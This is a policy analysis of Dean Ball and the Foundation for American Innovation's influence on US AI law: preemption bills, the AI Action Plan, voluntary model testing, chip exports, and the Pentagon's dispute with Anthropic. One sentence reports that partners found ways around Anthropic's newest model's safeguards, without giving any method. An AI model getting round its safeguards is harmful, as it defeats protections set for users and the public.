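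Ball illustrated the split with two companies. Character.AI has a popular companion chatbot but probably spends too little on research to meet the first trigger. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily but plans not to release a product until it reaches superintelligence, so it would have to publish a safety framework but not a model specification.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce both duties through civil penalties and court orders. Companies would have to publish their safety frameworks, but the bill does not explicitly require them to follow those frameworks. The FTC could still argue that a company deceived the public by breaking its published promises.

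In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to impose new requirements on how developers build, test or release AI models if those requirements concern algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still regulate how schools, therapists and state agencies use AI, and enforce general laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights.

### Which state laws Ball accepts

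Ball opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safeguards against catastrophe and allowed the state to sue them. He and two co-authors drafted a federal bill to override laws like it. In *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World, one of the co-authors described such laws as de facto bans on open research and publishing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

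State legislators then moved toward measures that Ball finds easier to accept. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability. All three would require large developers to publish their safety and security protocols. Newsom signed California's bill, SB 53, three days before Ball published "Be It Enacted". Ball wrote that his framework requirement built on this "recently signed California law", which many large companies had come to support.

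But Ball wanted a federal rule, and his bill could have displaced the state law it borrowed from. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on disclosure, but does not specify whether duties a state has just enacted count as new. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, would have been more clearly at risk if Congress had passed Ball's bill immediately.

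### The argument over preemption

Ball's case for preemption starts with the national market for AI. Developers offer the same models across the country, so a state that dictates how they build a model affects users everywhere. Congress has overridden state technology laws for similar reasons. In a separate history of preemption, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists them as preventing a fragmented industry, restraining states that would impose their preferences on others, and drawing on federal expertise.

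His next premise is that states are legislating so quickly, and on so many subjects, that their laws will conflict or at least distract developers. The evidence for this is mixed for bills on catastrophic risk. The California, New York and Michigan bills overlapped heavily, so a company might have been able to satisfy all three with much the same document. The premise is stronger for the many other state bills on pricing, discrimination and mental health.

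Ball also argues that AI is too new for legislators to know which rules will work, so early laws are likely to regulate the wrong things. This uncertainty can also count against preemption. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that preemption works best where people agree on the right federal rules. Ball accepts this and admits that people do not agree on the rules for AI. Experiments in different states might show which rules work, but Ball thinks the risk of bad laws outweighs that benefit.

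The last premise is that a short pause would be safe because existing law would still compensate victims and disclosure would alert the public to danger. Compensation comes after the injury, though, and disclosing a danger does not oblige a company to fix it. Three years is also a long time in AI. But Ball at least offers some federal rules in return, and the Carnegie history found that Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement.

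### The fight in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed the first major attempt to override state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost all of them that offered no replacement. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a New York state senator objected that the moratorium would leave states powerless even when AI caused measurable harm. Senate Republicans tried to save the measure by making compliance a condition of certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters tried again that fall through a must-pass bill, but failed.

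President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed his advisers to draft a legislative framework. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

When the White House released its framework in March 2026, Hammond responded with a commentary titled "The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress". A critical review, *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, praised the framework's section on free speech but called the framework "largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act" without putting anything in their place. Hammond supported a national framework but not the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn that he and Dillingham called a "disaster".

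On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Foundation for American Innovation told supporters that the bill was "structured like" Ball's "Be It Enacted". The draft's text supports part of that claim.

| Provision | "Be It Enacted" | Great American AI Act |
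|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | $1 billion in frontier AI research spending over 36 months | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Publish it | Publish it and comply with it |
| Intended model behavior | Publish a specification if the product has many users or is for children | No equivalent duty |
| Outside checks | Describe any use of outside evaluators | Hire a licensed verifier for audits twice a year |
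| Safety incidents | Describe reporting commitments in the framework | Report to CAISI within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protection from retaliation |
| Enforcement | FTC | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in; up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Lawsuits | Common law stays in force | Common law stays in force; licensed verifiers gain broad immunity |
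| State laws | Three-year bar on new developer duties in four subjects | Three-year bar on laws specifically regulating model development |
| After three years | Federal disclosure duties continue | Federal framework and audit duties lapse too, unless Congress renews them |

"Be It Enacted" and the draft both combine federal transparency rules with three years of preemption, and both still allow ordinary lawsuits. They define a developer almost identically, including anyone who "otherwise substantially modifies the weights or other parameters" of an existing model. But the draft goes much further in regulating companies. Its licensed verifiers resemble Ball's private governance more than anything in "Be It Enacted", except that large developers must use them and the law protects the verifiers rather than the developers. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed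 its catastrophic risk, which is much harder than confirming that a company had published a document.

Because the triggers differ, a company like Safe Superintelligence, Ball's own example, could fall outside the draft. It spends heavily but has no product, so its revenue could be too low. The draft is stricter than the California and New York laws about near misses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike those laws, the draft does not require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident.

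Ball's ban on state laws covers fewer subjects than the draft's but extends to rules on releasing models. The draft bans any state law aimed at model development, including existing ones, but lets states regulate what happens after a model is deployed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

Preemption quickly became the draft's main liability. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing its preemption and somewhat strengthening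 federal powers.

### A narrower bill, then none of the preemption

Obernolte and Trahan made changes of this kind in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Daniel King, a research fellow at FAI, called it the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier AI. The bill would override new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, rather than every state law on model development. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is stronger than any in "Be It Enacted", although companies would not need permission for ordinary releases.

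The bill's middle tier covers companies that have spent at least $1 billion on development over three years, the same threshold as in Ball's bill, but only if they also have more than $50 million in revenue. For the top tier, which faces the full safety assessment, the thresholds are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. King warned that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned any revenue, and urged Congress to apply the rules to companies that meet either threshold.

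King also argued that verifiers would compete to be rigorous, because the government could revoke their licenses and developers would avoid verifiers known to be slow or incompetent. The threat of losing a license supports his point better than competition does, because a developer that wants a fast, cheap assessment may not want a demanding one. Ball's certifiers would face the same problem.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By December 4, Congress had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious frontier bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing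 an advanced model, the kind of licensing Ball has tried to avoid. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases.

In 2025 Ball described transparency as a modest concession for developers to make in exchange for three years of preemption. The bills now before Congress would require much more than transparency from developers and would not preempt state laws in return.

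## Influence on Republican AI policy

Think tanks often claim credit when a government does something they recommended, but the government may have had its own reasons. To show that FAI influenced a policy, one should establish that an FAI writer made the argument before the government acted, that a known route connects that writer to the people who decided, and that nothing else explains the policy better. In its quarterly updates, FAI usually writes that a policy "reflects" or is "in line with" a fellow's work, claiming that the policy matches the work but not that the work caused it.

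FAI occasionally explains how it influenced a policy, though few of its larger claims include that kind of detail. FAI says Daniel King gave technical assistance on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. The bill targets unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance it.

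### The AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in the first days of his second term, and the White House published it on July 23, 2025. Dille reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that Ball had briefly been a non-resident senior fellow at FAI before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in mid-April. He returned to FAI on August 11. FAI was not his main employer before he joined OSTP. An undated Federation of American Scientists biography, *Dean Ball*, describes him as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who held the FAI post alongside that job.

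Ball said in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview he gave soon after leaving, that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it. When two agencies wanted different things, whoever was drafting decided between them. White House offices received the whole plan for comment about a month before its release.

Ball also said that by late April, about two weeks after he arrived, the draft was about 75 percent similar to the final version. He either wrote very quickly or built on work that OSTP had begun in January. Other people had many chances to shape the plan. Kratsios ran the office, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan advised on AI, and FedScoop reported that a public request for ideas had drawn more than 10,000 responses.

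Three unnamed White House officials later told the New York Post that Ball had exaggerated his role. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. The officials spoke during a public feud with Ball, a year after Kratsios had thanked him in a farewell message for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan". Such messages are usually generous, but Ball's account of the drafting is detailed and consistent with Kratsios's thanks. Ball was probably the main drafter, though his superiors could have removed anything they disliked.

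One provision encourages open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. According to the text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), such models help startups, researchers, and businesses with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. The provision lets developers decide whether to release a model's weights and calls for the Commerce Department to promote adoption by smaller businesses. Hammond had recommended something similar when the White House asked for ideas. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after the plan, he pointed to his proposal that federal purchasing should "promote adoption of open source AI". But Krishnan was already an advocate for open models inside the White House. He is a former general partner at a16z, which has campaigned against restrictions on them.

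The plan also tells agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" the same day to carry this out. Hammond had long complained that "AI ethicists" made models more biased by demanding that companies retrain them. He thought companies could largely satisfy the order by disclosing their training methods and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* also found the order milder than its name suggests but warned that officials could abuse it. Trump's wider campaign against diversity programs explains this provision better than FAI's publications do.

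FAI has a stronger claim to influence on data centers and exports. Thomas Hochman, its infrastructure director, had proposed faster environmental reviews and the use of federal land for data centers, and the plan includes both. FAI also says that a data center permitting order Trump signed with the plan took up key elements of its proposals. "The Closing Window to Win", a paper by other FAI colleagues, made recommendations that Hammond saw echoed in the plan's "full-stack AI export packages", which bundle American chips, models and software for foreign buyers. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a hostile profile, calls Ball the primary architect of both the permitting order and the export order. So FAI's staff had made specific proposals, and someone with FAI ties then drafted similar policies. AI companies and energy developers wanted faster permits too, so the administration might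 well have done much of this without FAI.

Other think tanks also recognized their own ideas in the plan. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* finds that the plan "aligns closely" with R Street's submissions, and the Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* links the plan's deregulation to Reason's testimony. FAI did not get everything it wanted. Hammond had asked for a review of how AI could enable mass surveillance under existing rules, and he called the plan's lack of a strategy on privacy and civil liberties a major omission.

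The plan has so far produced limited results. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that, of 103 recommendations, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54 by August 27, 2026. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for the export program but had not publicly named a priority package.

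### Voluntary testing before release

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers share certain frontier models with the government for a national security review up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a mandatory license. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the order reflected Ball's case for testing dangerous cyber and biological capabilities through voluntary agreements instead of an "FDA for AI". Ball had made that case in the spring in a *Lawfare* essay titled "A Voluntary Path to Pre-Deployment AI Vetting".

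Ball did not think the order was voluntary. In a June 26 essay, he wrote that it "was really establishing a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", SmarterX reported. FAI's update crediting Ball with the order mentions a program launched on June 29, so it was published after he had criticized the order.

FAI was describing the order's wording, and Ball how he expected it to work. If Ball is right, the government adopted his language but also something close to the policy he opposed. A company that needs federal contracts or the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a review. The administration could also apply pressure in other ways. That same month, according to the Wilson Center, it used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

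Ball also objected to how officials were making these decisions. Richmond (2026) reported in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* his warning that about 15 people were improvising AI governance and bypassing civilian experts. Ball feared that intelligence agencies could end up controlling access to frontier models if they took over testing and classified it. In his June 26 essay, he complained that senior officials had fired a technically expert head of CAISI within days of the appointment.

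Hammond wanted a firmer rule than Ball did, and an order that developers may decline falls short of it. In July 2025 he praised the leading labs for sharing information voluntarily but wrote that omitting or delaying it "shouldn't even be an option".

CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the spring of 2026, which extended its voluntary testing to all five leading American labs. FAI says this "delivers on what Dean urged". The agreements closely match what he urged, but the idea is older, as OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in August 2024, under President Biden. Anthropic's Mythos model had also just alarmed banks and the Treasury, which gave officials an urgent reason to test the remaining labs' models.

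Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who directed FAI's AI policy team in early 2026, is now a senior advisor at CAISI, according to a Revolving Door Project profile, which does not connect her to the agreements. Ball's best claim to influence is that the Action Plan he drafted reaffirmed CAISI's job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, requires companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination can include applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Ball argued that the law brought in the EU's AI Act "through the back door" and that the Justice Department should challenge the most clearly unconstitutional state AI laws, starting with Colorado's.

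In spring 2026, the department intervened in *xAI v. Weiser*, a suit by Elon Musk's AI company against Colorado's attorney general, and asked the court to block the law. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that this was the first time the department had moved to invalidate a state AI law, and that the decision "follows" Ball's argument.

FAI does not say when Ball first called for a lawsuit. He opposed such laws before the case, since his October 2025 bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over algorithmic discrimination. But the administration also had its own plan by the time of the case. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump criticized Colorado's by name, and in January the Justice Department set up the task force the order had called for. xAI had commercial reasons to sue, and its suit gave the department a case to join. Ball may have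 helped to make Colorado's law the standard example of a bad state law among Republicans, but the department would probably have intervened without him.

### Chips for China

FAI's writers have often argued against the administration on AI chip exports. In the summer of 2025, when the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in exchange for a share of the revenue, Hammond criticized the agreement in "Trump's Misguided Chips Deal with China," published in *City Journal*. That autumn he published "No Blackwell Chips for Beijing" in *The American Conservative*. Blackwell was then Nvidia's most advanced line of chips.

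Hammond's case against selling advanced chips to China depends on electricity. In his response to the Action Plan, he wrote that China has far less trouble than the United States in supplying and transmitting power, so it could leap ahead if it caught up on AI hardware. On this reasoning, advanced chips are the constraint that Washington can still control. He also supports location verification, which would let authorities check whether an exported chip is still where the buyer said it would be. The Action Plan recommended exploring this.

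Nvidia objects that export bans give the Chinese market to Huawei and reduce the revenue American companies need for research. A ban could also push Chinese developers to build on Chinese hardware sooner. Hammond's argument weakens as Huawei gets closer to making enough good chips to replace Nvidia's.

Ball is more doubtful about controls on chipmaking machines. According to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), he argued before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in late 2025 that these controls cost American firms a great deal while doing little to slow China. He proposed reforms to fix both problems. His view is compatible with Hammond's, because a government could withhold finished chips while changing its rules on machinery. Controls on machinery work poorly if Chinese factories can buy similar equipment or its parts from other countries.

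In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds, but he excluded Blackwell. The administration therefore kept the Blackwell restriction named in Hammond's title, but he had good reason to oppose the H200 sales because the chip is much more powerful than the H20, which he had already objected to. The Wilson Center found no major revision of the Biden-era controls on chips or chipmaking equipment by August 2026. Hammond can welcome the surviving controls, but the Biden administration wrote them, and Ball's reforms had not led to a major change.

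### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation for vendors considered too dangerous for defense contracts. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ball, then at FAI full time, called the move "a psychotic power grab" and "almost certainly illegal".

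His colleagues made the same complaint more politely. Graves and Bodach published a set of reactions titled "Blacklisting Anthropic Weakens U.S. AI Leadership". Hwang and Roland's court brief, which included an argument about fair process, supported Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the government's action while the case continued.

FAI's writers got more press attention on this subject than on any other. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) called Ball "the go-to expert" on the dispute and listed his appearances on CNN and *The New York Times*'s Ezra Klein Show. The Pentagon did not change its position. According to Richmond, by June it was cutting its Anthropic contracts, with the aim of reaching zero by the end of the year, while other federal agencies kept using the company's models.

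FAI's staff had stated their views clearly and had good access to reporters, but the Pentagon still did the opposite of what they wanted. Other agencies kept using Anthropic's models, which fits FAI's position better, but they may simply have found the models useful.

### Fellowships, podcasts and courts

FAI also tries to influence policy by training the people who will make it. In the summer of 2025, it launched the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, a six-week program for early- and mid-career professionals with seminars, simulations and a weekend retreat. Two fellows from the first round took AI jobs at the White House, according to FAI. Later rounds ran part-time for eight weeks, and the second and third had 20 fellows each. Speakers covered subjects including computing power, energy, national security and the effects of AI on families.

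The AI Policy Leadership Network, which FAI runs with two partners, is for more established people. Its first group has almost 40 members, who come from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. They have visited AI developers in San Francisco and meet senior policymakers at private dinners in Washington.

These programs may matter more than any single paper. Few congressional or agency staff know much about AI, and those who learn about it through FAI may later ask its fellows for advice on a bill. But many participants already had policy jobs when they applied, and FAI has not published evidence that they later acted differently from their colleagues. The two White House hires show that FAI chose promising people, and perhaps that it helped them.

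FAI's podcasts give its staff regular contact with officials and companies. *The Dynamist* has interviewed Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr, Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa, and two a16z employees, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy. Hwang started a weekly news program, *The Frontier*, in early 2026, and its early episodes covered the Anthropic dispute.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) describes Hwang's newest project, a "rapid-response legal team" that will bring public interest cases and train lawyers who understand AI. FAI expects courts to settle many AI disputes because Congress is deadlocked and presidents increasingly act alone. Hwang was previously general counsel of the AI company Inflection and Google's first global policy lead for AI. The project's stated targets include government overreach and "incumbent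 rent-seeking," so it could oppose large AI companies. FAI's earlier AI briefs mostly helped them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, Hwang asked an appeals court to pause a class action that he said could be a "death knell" for the company.

The influence of FAI's court filings is easier to assess than that of most of its other work. Judges explain their decisions in written opinions, which may cite a brief or adopt its argument.

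### How outsiders rate FAI

FAI's rise drew press attention in 2025, when Politico ran a short profile of its influence on AI policy and *Inc.* published the "Rave-Throwing Think Tank" profile. This coverage confirms that FAI has standing in Washington, but does not show which policies would have been different without FAI.

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog that tracks officials' ties to business, agrees that FAI is influential and considers this a problem. It connects FAI to Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, and reports that FAI took part in the AI working group of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's blueprint for a second Trump term. Besides Kratsios and Brown-Heidenreich, the former FAI people it lists in government include Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council; Jon Askonas, on the State Department's policy planning staff;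 and Seth Newkirk, an adviser at the State Department.

The list shows that FAI's former staff and fellows could get their proposals read, but not that they promoted FAI's ideas once in office. Kratsios may have brought influence to FAI rather than gained it there, because he had already been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term when he joined FAI's board.

FAI and its critics also have reasons to overstate its power. FAI needs to persuade donors that their money changes policy, and the Revolving Door Project wants to show that industry's friends run the government. The officials who called Ball irrelevant had the opposite incentive. Small, checkable facts, such as that King helped with a bill or that the White House hired two fellows, are therefore more useful than any of the general claims about FAI's power.

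### Reactions to Ball's move to OpenAI

Ball told Axios that the frontier lab was "a new kind of institution under the sun" and that he wanted to help shape it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, welcomed him in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, saying "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing". Graves and Bodach called Ball's move "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit".

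The administration's allies were much less pleased. In July, Ball wrote on X that the White House would eventually decide to create regulatory risk for American companies that used Chinese models. Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so discouraging their use could help OpenAI sell its own. Ball replied that he had been predicting the policy and did not think it was a good idea.

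Dean Ball argued that federal agencies were already sending companies a message by blocking their own employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, then called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Michael said the bans came from a "democratic process". The New York Post later reported a warning from White House officials that hiring Ball could damage OpenAI's relationship with the government. OpenAI responded that Ball's job was research, not lobbying.

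The Revolving Door Project is concerned that Ball's views serve his employer. It points out that he supports federal preemption of state AI laws, one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities, and that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. But Ball had been arguing for preemption since at least 2024, so his support for it did not originate with his job there. It is less clear whether he will still criticize OpenAI or the officials whose favor it needs. Paul Roetzer, the head of SmarterX, predicted that the administration would make life "pretty miserable" for OpenAI and that Ball's job might not last long. He expected Ball to quit if OpenAI asked him to tone down his writing. According to SmarterX, the first sign of such pressure would be Ball publishing less in his newsletter or criticizing the administration less harshly.
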